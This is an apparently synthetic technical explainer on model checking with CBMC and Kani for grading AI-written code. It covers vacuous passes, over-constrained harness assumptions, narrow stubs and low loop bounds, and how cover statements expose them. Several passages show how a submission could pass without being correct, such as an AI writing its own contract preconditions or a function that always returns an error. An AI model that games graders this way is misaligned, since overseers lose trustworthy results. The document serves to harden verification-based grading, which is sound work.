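# Proof harness assumptions and vacuous passes when a model checker grades code

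## What a model checker's pass says about a piece of code

A model checker is a program that searches all executions of some code, within limits, for one that breaks a stated property. It checks whether any input values lead to a crash, a bad memory access or a failed assertion, whereas a test runs the code only on inputs that somebody picked. If such values exist, the model checker can print an example, and if it can rule them out, it reports success.

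Model checking is an appealing way to grade code that AI systems write because the verdict doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste or on which test cases someone thought of. The grader (the person or program that sets the task, runs the model checker and assigns the score) gives the AI model under test a programming task and gets back a function. To check that function, the model checker needs a small driver called the proof harness, which creates the inputs, restricts them where that seems necessary, calls the function and states what must hold. The verdict covers only the inputs that the harness allows. Faulty code therefore passes if the harness excludes every input on which the code fails, and any code passes if the harness excludes all inputs.

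### Properties that need no specification

Formal verification usually begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the code should do. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Model Checking* that AI-written code often lacks one, that the developers who deploy it rarely understand every function, and that writing specifications by hand is infeasible at scale.

Checking for crashes and memory errors avoids the problem. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes properties specific to one program from those that apply to any program, such as memory safety, which requires that code never touch memory that it has not allocated or that has gone out of scope. A grader can apply that rule to a sorting routine and a packet parser without knowing what either is for. Amusuo and colleagues attribute up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in C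 and C++ codebases to memory safety defects. Their example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which an out-of-bounds read took down 8.5 million machines.

The two main tools in this area are CBMC, for C, and Kani, for Rust. Kani translates Rust into CBMC's internal program format and runs CBMC on the result. The Rust compiler rules out many memory errors, but Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Kani* that the compiler does not guarantee the safety of code in blocks marked "unsafe", functional correctness, or the absence of panics. A panic is a controlled crash that happens when an index runs past the end of an array, an addition overflows, or code unwraps a missing value.

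Both tools automatically insert an assertion at each array access, pointer dereference or arithmetic operation that could go wrong, so the harness can be tiny. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, count eight built-in properties enabled by default in each tool. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmarking framework for Rust vulnerabilities, includes a trial of Kani on a known out-of-bounds write in a published Rust library. It reports that a two-line harness, with no property written for the task, exposed the fault, and that the out-of-bounds write was no longer reachable in the patched library.

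The search also reaches faults that tests miss. The tutorial Kani's *First steps* has a function of one 32-bit number that panics on exactly one value, 1023. Ten thousand random inputs almost certainly miss it, since only one input in about four billion fails, while Kani reports the panic at once. Delmas and colleagues describe a case from production code, in Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, where 16,777,216 fuzzing runs over more than ten minutes found nothing and Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. (The assertion in that case compared the code with a reference implementation, so somebody did have to write a property.)

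A pass on crash-freedom doesn't show that the code does its job. A function that ignores its arguments and returns zero never crashes, so it gets a perfect score. A task-specific assertion in the harness can check some of the intended behavior, but that requires writing part of a specification.

### A function that fails on half its inputs

The following Rust function computes the average of two small numbers.

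```rust
fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

The type `u8` holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Rust computes `a + b` in that type before it divides. For 200 and 100 the sum is 300, which does not fit, so a debug build panics. According to Kani's tutorial, Rust's optimised release builds leave out the overflow check by default. Without the check, the sum wraps round to 44 and `mean` returns 22 instead of 150.

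There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs. For a given `a`, the sum overflows when `b` is at least 256 − `a`, which happens for exactly `a` values of `b`, so the number of failing pairs is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 255 = 32,640, just under half. Any decent test suite would catch this, but the numbers are small enough to check by hand. The fault is old and went unnoticed in the midpoint calculation of binary search routines. An article in Communications of the ACM explains the correction that Joshua Bloch proposed.

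A Kani harness for `mean` looks like this:

```rust
#[cfg(kani)]
#[kani::proof]
fn check_mean() {
    let a: u8 = kani::any();
    let b: u8 = kani::any();
    mean(a, b);
}
```

The attribute `#[kani::proof]` marks the function as a harness. Each call to `kani::any()` produces a nondeterministic input, a value that stands for every value of its type at once, so these few lines cover all 65,536 pairs. The harness contains no assertion of its own because Kani adds the overflow check. The decisive lines of the output are:

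```
Failed Checks: attempt to add with overflow
VERIFICATION:- FAILED
```

By default, Kani reports only the failing check. Its concrete playback option also prints a counterexample, which is a set of values that trigger the failure. Here that might be `a = 200` and `b = 100`, or any other of the 32,640 failing pairs. A developer can confirm the failure by replaying the values as an ordinary test. Training material from Ferrous Systems demonstrates concrete playback on a similar addition.

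The simplest repair does the addition in a wider type:

```rust
fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
    ((a as u16 + b as u16) / 2) as u8
}
```

The largest possible sum is now 510, below the 65,535 that a `u16` can hold, and half of that, 255, fits in a `u8`. The same harness reports `VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL`.

Bloch's correction, `a + (b - a) / 2`, works when `b` is at least as large as `a`, which is always true of the two ends of a search range. If the arguments are arbitrary, `b` can be smaller than `a`. The subtraction then goes below zero, and Kani reports a new failure. The tutorial suggests removing the failure with an assumption about the order of the arguments, then notes that the assumption creates a new way to misuse the function. This is a fairly typical way for assumptions to get into harnesses. The harness's author sees a failure, judges the input unrealistic, sometimes correctly,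 and rules it out.

An assume statement rules inputs out by discarding every execution in which its condition is false. Kani's *Function assume* defines it as exiting the program when the condition does not hold, with the exit counted as successful. An assert statement reports a failure if its condition is false. CBMC has the same constructs under other names.

| Purpose | Kani (Rust) | CBMC (C) |
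|---|---|---|
| Create a nondeterministic input | `kani::any()` | `nondet_uint()` and similar functions |
| Discard executions where `c` is false | `kani::assume(c)` | `__CPROVER_assume(c)` |
| Report a failure where `c` is false | `assert!(c)` | `__CPROVER_assert(c, "description")` |
| Mark the harness | `#[kani::proof]` | `--function harness` on the command line |

In C, the example has the fault with `int` arguments but not with 8-bit arguments, because C widens small integers to `int` before adding them.

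### From code to formula

A bounded model checker translates the code and harness together into one logical formula over individual bits, rather than running the function 65,536 times. It first unrolls each loop into a fixed number of copies of the loop body. This number is the unwinding bound, and it limits every verdict. The checker then gives every assignment in the program a fresh variable, which turns the program into a set of equations. The resulting formula goes to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values for the variables that make the whole formula true. In the C tutorial in *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023), a nine-line function that computes absolute values becomes a formula with 221 variables and 203 clauses, which the solver settles in about four milliseconds.

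Kolyakov and colleagues write the formula with two parts, one for the executions and one for the violated property, and they fold the harness's restrictions into the first part. For judging a pass it helps to give the restrictions a letter of their own:

E ∧ A ∧ ¬P

E describes the executions of the code up to the check, A contains the assumptions the harness makes before that point, P is the property, and ¬P is its violation. The symbol ∧ means "and". If the formula is satisfiable, some execution of the code meets the assumptions and violates the property, and the solver's assignment is the counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, no such execution exists, and the tool reports success.

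For the first version of `mean`, with s for the true sum, the parts are:

- E: a and b lie between 0 and 255, and s = a + b
- A: nothing, since the harness has no assume statement
- P: s ≤ 255

The values a = 200, b = 100 and s = 300 satisfy E and violate P, so the model checker reports a failure. In the repaired version, P becomes s ≤ 65,535. No pair of 8-bit numbers can violate that, so the formula is unsatisfiable because the code is safe on every input.

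A contains only the assumptions that come before the check, because an assume statement does not affect earlier assertions. In an example from the manual for CBMC and related tools, an assertion that x equals 100 fails even though an assumption that x equals 100 follows it. The assertion would pass if the two lines were swapped.

### Passes in which nothing was checked

There is a second way for E ∧ A ∧ ¬P to be unsatisfiable. An assignment that makes the whole conjunction true must also make E ∧ A true. If nothing satisfies E ∧ A, then nothing satisfies the longer formula either, and that holds for every P. Suppose somebody adds two lines to the harness for `mean`:

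```rust
kani::assume(a > 200);
kani::assume(a < 100);
```

No number is both above 200 and below 100, so no execution gets past the second line. The original, faulty `mean` therefore passes, and so does a `mean` whose entire body is a deliberate panic. In both cases "unsatisfiable" is the right answer to the formula the solver received, but the verdict carries no information about the function.

A successful verdict of this sort is a vacuous pass, because no execution reaches the property and the model checker has checked nothing. The tools' makers warn about this. Kroening and colleagues say that harness writers must make sure that some inputs can satisfy the assumptions, because otherwise the check "will pass vacuously". Delmas and colleagues give `assume(false)` as the extreme case and recommend reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code itself. The CProver manual's *Modeling with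 Assumptions* gives a short example in which a program assumes that x is positive, then assumes that x is negative, and the assertion that 0 equals 1 then holds vacuously.

Neither tool treats such a harness as an error. Kani's developers explain in its FAQ that `kani::assume(false)` blocks all paths after it and that this is expected behaviour. The detailed output should then give later checks the status "unreachable". But a grader that reads only the last line of the report sees "successful", as it does for the repaired function.

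Contradictions are rarely as obvious as a > 200 next to a < 100. The two conditions may be in different files, or one may be inside a helper function that builds valid inputs. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), which describes checking flight software for small drones, notes that it is easy to add assumptions to CBMC that nothing can satisfy. It also notes that annotations that are each correct alone can be wrong in combination.

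A missing property can also make a pass vacuous. When Kroening and colleagues first run CBMC (version 5.12) on their absolute-value function, they switch on no checks, and the function contains no assertions. CBMC reports zero verification conditions and then prints `VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL`. Here E and A are fine, but ¬P is empty, so there is no violation to look for. With the check for signed overflow switched on, the same function fails on −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits. Sun and colleagues' system guards against this by recording a success with zero checked conditions as inconclusive. Counting conditions can still miss contradictory assumptions, though, because the model checker may generate a condition for the assertion and only then find that no execution satisfies what comes before it.

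The idea is older than software model checking. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" to work by Beer and colleagues published in 2001, on specifications of the form "if this happens, that must follow". Such a rule holds trivially in a design where "this" never happens. A harness has the same logical form, since the model checker proves that the property holds if the assumptions hold. Beer and colleagues worked on hardware at IBM, and *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes their experience that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs, and that each time this pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure comes from engineers' hardware specifications, so it is not an estimate for proof harnesses in C or Rust, but it suggests that competent people produce vacuous passes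 quite often when nobody looks for them.

### Passes in which the failing inputs are missing

An assumption can also hide the fault while leaving the model checker many executions to search. Four versions of the harness for the faulty `mean` show how small the differences between these cases are.

| Assumption in the harness | Input pairs let through | Pairs that overflow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
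| none | 65,536 | 32,640 | failed |
| `a <= 128 && b <= 128` | 16,641 | 1 | failed |
| `a < 128 && b < 128` | 16,384 | 0 | successful |
| `a > 200 && a < 100` | 0 | 0 | successful |

Capping both inputs at 128 leaves one failing pair, 128 and 128, and an exhaustive search finds it. This is a strength of the method, because an assumption hides a fault only if it removes every input that triggers it. Lowering the cap to 127 removes that pair, and the faulty function passes.

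The pass with the cap at 127 is not vacuous, because the model checker examined 16,384 pairs and proved that none of them overflows. A program that calls `mean` only with values below 128 could rely on the result. Whether the assumption is legitimate depends on what callers must do. A precondition is a condition that callers must meet before they call a function, and an assume statement is the normal way to put one into a harness. CBMC's *Proof harnesses*, part of a training course for the tool, states that the programmer who calls the function must ensure that the assumptions are true, and that the proof does not hold in any context where they are false.

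The task doesn't require callers of `mean` to pass values below 128, so the harness with that cap is over-constrained, meaning it excludes inputs the code can receive in real use. This harness is also harder to catch than the contradictory one. A cover statement checks whether at least one execution reaches a given point. If it is placed just before the call to `mean`, it fails for the contradictory harness in the last row of the table, which exposes the empty search. It succeeds for the over-constrained harness in the row above, because 16,384 input pairs reach the call.

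## How a harness comes to exclude inputs that matter

Someone writing a harness creates inputs, restricts them, replaces some of the functions that the code calls, picks build options and loop bounds, then calls the code and checks the result. Any of these steps can exclude inputs or behaviours that occur in real use. Only some of these exclusions are assume statements, so searching a harness for "assume" will miss the rest.

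### Creating the inputs

Harness authors often wrap `kani::any()` in a generator, a helper function that builds inputs of the right shape. This generator for `mean` contains no assume statement:

```rust
fn small_number() -> u8 {
    let n: u8 = kani::any();
    n % 128
}
```

If the harness draws both arguments from `small_number`, the effect is the same as assuming that both are below 128, and the faulty `mean` passes.

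Generators for linked structures tend to leave out more inputs, because someone has to write code for each shape. FreeRTOS, an open-source operating system for small embedded devices, has CBMC harnesses for much of its networking code. One harness that Tuttle and Kanhere revised in *Modify CBMC proofs to make assumptions about malloc explicit* puts at most one segment into a socket's wait queue. If the code mishandles two waiting segments, this harness will not detect the bug.

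A C harness also allocates memory for buffers, and their size limits which inputs are checked. CBMC's *Proof assumptions* gives the example of a network packet modeled as any buffer of up to 1,024 bytes. A successful run shows memory safety for packets up to that size and leaves longer ones unchecked. Even if the harness sets no limit, CBMC can only model objects up to some maximum size. Fixing the size restricts the inputs further. Amusuo and colleagues found a FreeRTOS harness that fixed the packet length at an invalid value, and they point out that fixed sizes can hide defects that only smaller packets trigger.

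A harness can also exclude inputs by constraining how fields relate to each other. CBMC's guide describes a harness that picks an arbitrary value for a structure's `size` field, then allocates exactly that many bytes for its `buffer` pointer. The pointer is therefore either null or valid for the stated size. A parser that trusts an attacker-controlled length field can pass under this harness, because the harness never pairs a non-null buffer with the wrong size.

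A harness also restricts pointer inputs if memory allocation cannot fail. Some FreeRTOS proofs relied on the unstated assumption that `malloc` never returns a null pointer, and Tuttle and Kanhere's patch makes this explicit in a dozen files. In two of them, the new assumption is inside a replacement for FreeRTOS's own allocator, so allocation never fails in the code under test either, and a missing null check goes unnoticed. According to the Ubuntu Manpages entry for CBMC, `malloc` can return null by default since version 6.0, but an assumption that the pointer is not null excludes that case.

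### Assume statements and why people write them

An assume statement that somebody adds to silence a counterexample can remove much more than the failing inputs. The cap on the arguments of `mean` is an example:

```rust
kani::assume(a < 128 && b < 128);
```

This line leaves only 25% of all pairs. Besides the 32,640 failing ones, it removes 16,512 on which `mean` works. The weakest assumption that gets rid of the failures is that a + b is at most 255, which would leave 32,896 pairs. The cap is just easier to write. (The obvious line, `kani::assume(a + b <= 255)`, does its addition in 8 bits and so overflows in the harness itself.)

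Removing counterexamples this way is reasonable in principle. A harness runs a function in isolation, on inputs that the rest of the program may never produce, so some of the reported failures are false alarms. Amusuo and colleagues, in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, use these false alarms to build the harness. They start with few restrictions, derive the smallest precondition that removes each reported violation, and then check whether any function that supplies the value can break that precondition. If one can, the violation was a real defect. They had no automatic tool for this last step and relied on experience and intuition to decide which preconditions to check. A harness writer who skips this step and turns every counterexample into an assumption will get a harness that allows only inputs on which the code works.

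Developers also exclude inputs to reduce running time. The queue-creation harness in FreeRTOS (2019) takes an arbitrary queue length and item size, then assumes that at least one of them equals a preset constant. The comment above the line reads "Allow CBMC to run in a reasonable amount of time." The assumption probably helps because the storage a queue needs depends on the product of the two numbers, and multiplying by a constant is much easier for a SAT solver than multiplying two unknowns. If both numbers have 32 bits, about one pair in two billion satisfies the assumption. The choice is better than that ratio suggests, because each number still takes every possible value while the other is fixed. But the proof misses any fault that occurs only when neither number equals the preset constant.

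The README for the same FreeRTOS proof lists a different main assumption, that the computation of the queue's total size does not overflow. The harness has no line stating this, so a reader has to check both files to learn what the pass covers.

Authors also restrict inputs to the range they see in normal use. For example, packets on a given network may rarely exceed 1,024 bytes, and the arguments of `mean` may usually be percentages. But a model checker is most useful on the unusual inputs that nobody thought to test, and an attacker can choose any packet size.

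Assumptions written by different people can contradict each other. Suppose somebody rewrites `mean` with Bloch's formula, which needs `b` to be at least as large as `a`, and adds `kani::assume(b > a)` to the harness. Later, somebody restores the original `mean` but leaves the assumption in place, and a colleague switches the harness to a shared input generator that contains `kani::assume(a > b)`. Each condition alone allows 32,640 pairs. The faulty `mean` overflows on 16,256 of those, so Kani reports the fault. Together the conditions allow no pairs, so the harness passes vacuously. If both assumptions had used `>=`, the 256 pairs with equal arguments would remain, half of them would overflow, and Kani would report the fault.

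The restriction can also be in a function contract, outside the harness. A contract attaches a precondition and a postcondition to the function itself, and the model checker assumes the precondition when it checks the function. Kolyakov and colleagues show both styles for a function `inc` that adds one to a 32-bit number. The self-contained harness creates an arbitrary x and assumes that x is below 100. In the contract style, a `requires` clause above `inc` sets the same limit, and the harness only calls `inc(kani::any())`.

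Both styles check the same 100 values. In Rust, `inc` overflows on one input, 4,294,967,295, and both styles exclude it, along with more than four billion harmless values. A reader who opens only the contract harness sees an unrestricted input. If the AI model being graded writes both the contract and the function, it also chooses the inputs on which the model checker examines its code.

### Stubs that return too little

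The checked code usually calls other functions, and including all of them can make the model checker's formula too large to solve. A harness may therefore replace some of them with simplified versions called stubs. A stub's return value is an input to the checked code, so a stub that returns too narrow a range of values hides faults in the same way as an overly narrow assumption about an argument.

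Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOUP*, which describes a system that generates harnesses, give an example where the difference is a single value. A slightly tidied version of the code looks like this:

```c
void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)    /* should be i < n */
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}
```

The comparison is off by one. For a count of n, the loop writes n + 1 elements, from `dst[0]` to `dst[n]`. The caller in the example passes a buffer with ten elements, so the writes stay inside the buffer while the count is at most 9 and go one past its end when the count is 10. The harness replaces `get_record_count` with a stub:

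```c
size_t get_record_count(void) {
    uint8_t ret = nondet_uint8();
    __CPROVER_assume(ret < 10);
    return ret;
}
```

The largest count is now 9, so the last write goes to `dst[9]`, and CBMC finds no violation with the ten-element buffer. If the condition is `ret <= 10` instead, the stub can also return 10, and CBMC reports an out-of-bounds write to `dst[10]`. A count of 10 means that the buffer is full, which is an ordinary situation.

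The harness printed in *AutoSOUP* allocates a buffer of arbitrary size. With such a buffer, CBMC would report an out-of-bounds write under either stub, and even for the corrected loop, because the count could be five when the buffer is only three bytes long. Whoever writes the harness therefore has to relate the count to the buffer's size, and can easily be off by one in doing so.

Some stubs return a single value. In the FreeRTOS harnesses, one stub always reports that the network task is ready, so proofs that use it can't find faults in the code that runs when the task isn't ready. Other stubs leave out side effects. When CBMC meets a call to a function that it has no code for, it prints a warning and assumes that the function returns an arbitrary value and changes nothing else. But most C functions do change something else, such as a global variable or memory behind a pointer, and CBMC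 doesn't check what the caller does after such a change.

CBMC's guide recommends that a stub fill the objects it receives with arbitrary data and assert that its arguments are valid. If the stub instead assumed they were valid, the model checker would discard every execution in which the code under test calls the stubbed function with invalid arguments, when those executions should count as failures.

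### Build options and loop bounds

C projects often switch features on and off at compile time, and the model checker analyzes only the code that the compiler keeps. The configuration for the queue-creation proof in FreeRTOS turns off the trace facility and run-time statistics, so the proof cannot find faults in code that depends on those options. According to the FreeRTOS documentation, the proof for a related function that creates queues in memory supplied by the caller covers both settings of the option for dynamic memory allocation, which requires an extra run.

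When a loop has an unwinding bound, the tool adds an assumption that excludes executions needing more iterations than the bound allows. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh show the unrolled loop ending in an assume statement that the loop condition is false, which discards those executions. In an example from DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm*, a function takes x and y, with x below y, and counts the steps from x up to y. With a bound of three and no further checks, CBMC drops every execution in which y exceeds x by more than three. An assertion that the count never exceeds three would pass, although it is false when x = 0 and y = 4.

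The same thing can happen to `process_record`. A bound of 10 produces 10 copies of the loop body, which write `dst[0]` to `dst[9]`. The faulty write is the eleventh, so it never enters the formula, even if the stub correctly allows a count of 10. Low bounds are easy to leave in place. CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?* says the tool's starter kit, a template for new proofs, bounds every loop at 1 unless the author changes it.

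A low bound can make the whole pass vacuous. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows a loop of 10,000 iterations followed by an assertion that is always false. With a low bound, every execution ends inside the loop, so none reaches the assertion.

An unwinding assertion catches a loop bound that is too small. After the last copy of the loop body, the tool asserts that the loop condition is false instead of assuming it, so the check fails if the loop could run longer. CBMC has added these assertions by default since version 6.0, and Kolyakov and colleagues found them switched on in all 24 projects they studied, so established projects seem to handle this well. A home-made grader could still run without them, because older versions of CBMC need an extra option, `--no-standard-checks` turns them off along with the other default checks, and they don't work with `--cover`, the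 option for coverage runs. The CProver manual lists loop bounds without unwinding assertions among the settings that give unsound results. CBMC prints a warning when they are missing, but this helps only if the grader keeps the warnings.

Unwinding assertions check only whether the loop bound is large enough for the inputs the harness allows. If the harness limits strings to 20 characters, loops over those strings finish within the bound and the assertions hold, regardless of what longer strings would do. Amusuo and colleagues ran into such a limit when they reintroduced known vulnerabilities into embedded operating systems. One vulnerability, CVE-2023-6749, needed a string length of 32, but their default was 20.

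### Executions that end before the check

The last step is to call the function and check what it did. Harnesses often put this step inside an `if`. Two FreeRTOS harnesses in Tuttle and Kanhere's patch initialise the network buffers and call the function under test only if the initialisation succeeded. If the condition is false, the execution ends without a failure, as it would with an assume statement.

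The more awkward case for a grader is a condition that depends on the code under test. Suppose the task asks for `try_mean`, which returns either the average or an error, and the harness checks that the average lies between the two arguments:

```rust
if let Ok(m) = try_mean(a, b) {
    assert!(m >= a.min(b) && m <= a.max(b));
}
```

The inputs are unrestricted, there are no stubs, and there are no loops to bound. An implementation that returns an error for every pair still passes, because no execution reaches the assertion. Kani's built-in checks also apply to the body of `try_mean`, but they find no fault in a body that only returns an error. The same harness can therefore give a meaningful pass to one submission and a vacuous pass to the next, and a grader that validated the harness only once, on a good solution, would miss the vacuous pass. The same problem arises if the submitted code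 can exit the program or loop forever before the assertion. Kolyakov and colleagues found harnesses in real projects where execution stopped before the intended assertions, so this also happens when nobody is trying to pass a test.

### Preconditions and over-constraint

The task statement determines whether the line `kani::assume(a < 128 && b < 128)` is a mistake or a valid precondition. The code, harness and verdict are the same in both cases. If the task says that `mean` averages two percentages, each from 0 to 100, their sum is at most 200, so `(a + b) / 2` never overflows and the function that this report has been calling faulty is correct. The assumption is then a precondition that allows a slightly wider range of inputs than the task requires. If the task says only that `mean` averages two `u8` values, the assumption hides a fault.

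| The task promises | The harness assumes | Verdict on `(a + b) / 2` | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | failed | yes |
| nothing | both below 128 | successful | no |
| both at most 100 | both below 128 | successful | yes |
| both at most 100 | nothing | failed | no |

In the last row, the AI model under test wrote correct code but unfairly failed because the harness tried inputs that the task had ruled out. Deleting every assumption therefore doesn't solve the problem.

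An assumption is legitimate if every input that the task permits satisfies it. If R describes the permitted inputs and A the harness's assumptions, as in the formula E ∧ A ∧ ¬P, the condition is

R ⟹ A

For the percentages, R limits both numbers to at most 100, so both are below 128. If the task sets no limit, R allows all 65,536 pairs, and the pair 200 and 100 satisfies R but not A. To avoid unfair failures as well, A should not be much wider than R, and ideally the two are the same. A model checker could test whether R implies A if somebody wrote R as code. Usually, though, R exists only as a sentence or two of English in the task statement, and often the statement doesn't mention the range at all.

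If the task statement doesn't give an input range, it is better to add one before handing out the task, or to require the function to handle every value of its type. The AI model under test never sees a range that the author fills in while writing the harness, however sensible, and neither does anyone who later calls the function.

A harness assumption about an input also depends on the calling code to make it true. One FreeRTOS harness assumes that a buffer has room for an ARP packet, a message that asks which device holds a given network address. According to a comment, the function under test does not check this. The assumption is reasonable if the rest of the program always allocates enough memory, which a reviewer can check by reading the callers. But no caller can make such a guarantee about data from outside the program. CBMC's guide raises this point about the structure whose `size`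 field always matches its buffer, and questions whether a harness author should assume a match when the buffer comes from an untrusted adversary.

An assumption in a stub has to be checked against the function that the stub replaces, just as other assumptions are checked against the task statement. The assumption `ret < 10` is right if the real `get_record_count` can never return 10, but it hides a memory error if it can. Neither the harness nor CBMC's output shows whether it can, so somebody has to read the real function or its specification.

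## Checking that executions reach the assertions

Somebody has to compare a harness with the task statement to know whether its assumptions are right, but the model checker can determine by itself whether any execution gets through the harness to the assertions. A cover statement has the checker search for one execution that reaches a given point with a given condition true. It takes one line to write, and in the right place it exposes a vacuous pass.

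### How a model checker solves a cover statement

For an assertion P, the solver gets the formula E ∧ A ∧ ¬P. For a cover statement with condition c, it gets this one instead:

E ∧ A ∧ c

This is also the formula for the assertion "not c". The model checker therefore solves a cover statement as if it were that assertion and inverts the answer. A counterexample to "not c" is an execution that satisfies the cover statement. If there is no counterexample, no execution that the harness allows reaches the statement with c true. When c is `true`, the formula reduces to E ∧ A, which is unsatisfiable if the harness is contradictory.

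Kani's version is `kani::cover!(c)`, with `kani::cover!()` as shorthand for a condition that is always true. Kani's blog post on the macro uses it to check whether a 16-bit number above 8 can have a cube that wraps round to 8. Kani finds that it can, and concrete playback then prints one of 16386, 32770 and 49154.

The design document, Kani's *Cover statement*, translates each cover statement into two CBMC assertions:

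```c
__CPROVER_assert(false);
__CPROVER_assert(!c);
```

The first assertion fails if any execution reaches this point, and the second fails if one reaches it with c true. CBMC continues an execution past a failed assertion, so it gives a result for both. Kani can then distinguish a condition that is never true from a line that no execution reaches.

Slightly rearranged, the document's own example builds a vector of arbitrary length:

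```rust
let len: usize = kani::any();
kani::assume(len < 5);
let mut items: Vec<i32> = Vec::new();
while items.len() < len {
    items.push(kani::any());
}
kani::cover!(items.len() == 5);
```

Each pass through the loop adds one element, so the final vector has `len` elements. The assumption allows only lengths 0 to 4, but the cover statement needs a length of 5. The first of the two assertions fails because an execution with `len` = 0 reaches the line. The second holds on every execution. Kani therefore reports the cover as unsatisfiable, and the author learns that the harness never tries a vector of length 5. A bare `kani::cover!()` on the same line would have succeeded.

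If the task allows five elements, the repair is `len <= 5`. The loop can then run five times, so the unwinding bound may also have to rise. If the bound is too low, an unwinding assertion fails, and Kani reports any cover it could not satisfy as undetermined, because it may not have explored the execution that would satisfy the cover.

### Kani's results and the overall verdict

Kani's *Verification results*, part of the current documentation, lists the possible results for ordinary checks and for cover statements.

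| Result | Ordinary check | Cover statement |
|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | No execution violates the property, possibly because none reaches it | – |
| FAILURE | Some execution violates the property | – |
| SATISFIED | – | Some execution arrives with the condition true |
| UNSATISFIABLE | – | The condition is impossible at this point |
| UNREACHABLE | No execution reaches the check | No execution reaches the cover statement |
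| UNDETERMINED | Kani could not decide, for example because the code uses an unsupported feature | The same |

Kani can report SUCCESS for an ordinary check that is vacuous, because it automatically checks reachability only for assert macros, arithmetic and negation overflow, array indexing and division by zero. It doesn't do this for pointer dereferences, so a SUCCESS there may mean that no execution reached the dereference.

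With the contradictory harness, Kani reports the overflow check in `mean` as UNREACHABLE. A grader can't reject every report with an unreachable check, though, because many are harmless, such as those in functions the harness never uses. Kani's sample summary has 41 unreachable checks out of 786. An unreachable or unsatisfiable cover is more suspicious, according to the documentation, because someone wrote it expecting an execution to reach it.

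An unsatisfied cover does not change Kani's overall verdict. The same sample summary makes this plain:

```
 ** 0 of 786 failed (41 unreachable)
 ** 0 of 1 cover properties satisfied
VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL
```

Kani's developers chose this default because several harnesses may share a function that contains a cover statement, and a harness that isn't expected to reach the statement shouldn't fail. Their design document also describes an option, `--fail-uncoverable`, that would turn unsatisfied covers into failures. carolynzech's *cover_or_fail! macro* (2024) proposed a separate macro for the same purpose, and in its discussion another developer says that they never finished `--fail-uncoverable`. carolynzech closed the proposal a month later, pending more design work. Kani's *Releases* lists neither feature in its notes for versions 0.58 to 0.67. To treat an unsatisfied cover as a failure,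 a grader has to read the cover results and apply the rule itself.

The grader also has to know which covers to expect. Kani analyses only the code that it can trace from the harness, and carolynzech worried about cover statements in functions that the harness doesn't call. Kani can drop such a function before the analysis, and its cover then goes missing from the report without lowering the score. If the grader put in four covers, a result of "3 of 3 satisfied" means that one is missing. To detect this, the grader can name each cover with a fixed message as the second argument, as in `kani::cover!(x > y, "x can be greater than y")`, and look for every name in the output.

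### Cover statements in CBMC

The C version, `__CPROVER_cover(c)`, works only in CBMC's coverage mode, which `--cover cover` switches on. In an ordinary run it can't affect the verdict. zhassan-aws's feature request *Allow checking cover statements without --cover cover* shows that CBMC 5.49 warned about a function without a body and then ignored the statement.

Because this mode rules out unwinding assertions, a grader needs two runs. The ordinary run checks the properties and the loop bounds, and the coverage run looks for executions that satisfy the cover statements. In CBMC versions that add unwinding assertions by default, `--no-unwinding-assertions` turns them off, according to Debian's manual page. The coverage run reports SUCCESS for a cover when CBMC finds such an execution and FAILURE when it doesn't, so the grader must keep the two reports apart. A FAILURE in the coverage run indicates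 a problem with the harness or a loop bound that cut executions off too early. Kani's developers decided against using this mode because they would have had to run CBMC twice and merge the results.

With `--cover location`, CBMC automatically checks whether an execution can reach each basic block, a stretch of code without branches, which yields line coverage. According to CBMC's *Coverage checking*, this can take longer than checking the properties, because a program can have many more blocks than properties. A few hand-written cover statements should take much less time. CBMC also provides input values for each satisfied cover, and CPROVER's *Test Suite Generation with CBMC* uses coverage mode to produce test cases this way.

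### The assertion that must fail

An older trick needs no cover statement. The harness's author adds an assertion at the end that is always false:

```c
__CPROVER_assert(0, "end of harness reached");
```

An always-false assertion at the end of the harness fails if any execution reaches it, which is the result the harness author wants. If CBMC reports success for it, no execution reached the end. This check gives the same information as a bare cover statement, and it works in an ordinary run with unwinding assertions switched on.

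The drawback is that a healthy harness now produces a failed verdict. A grader can handle this in one run by requiring that the named assertion fail and every other check succeed. That run must not use `--stop-on-fail`, which ends the analysis at the first failure and could leave the other checks unfinished. Alternatively, the grader can do an extra run with `--property`, which restricts CBMC to a single check.

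In Rust, the position of the assertion matters more, because a failed `assert!` panics and ends the execution. Putting `assert!(false)` before the real checks makes them unreachable, so it should be the last line, preferably in a copy of the harness made only for this check. Kani's `#[kani::should_panic]` attribute marks such a copy as expected to panic. However, an overflow inside `mean` is also a panic, so a harness for the faulty version could meet that expectation without any execution reaching the last line. A cover statement avoids this problem because it applies to a specific point in the code.

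### Where to put the cover statements

Four positions catch most of the ways in which a harness can stop executions or exclude inputs.

1. **After the last assumption, before the call.** A bare cover here shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other. It has to follow all of them.
2. **After the call returns.** This one fails if the loop bound discards every execution, or if the function exits the program on every input.
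3. **Beside each assertion, inside the same `if`.** For `try_mean`, which returned either an average or an error, the place is inside the branch that handles an average. An implementation that always returns an error leaves this cover unreachable.
4. **At boundary values that the task statement allows.** Typical conditions are the smallest and largest number, an empty and a full buffer, two equal arguments, or a failed memory allocation. They go after the assumptions or, for a stub, after it has returned its value.

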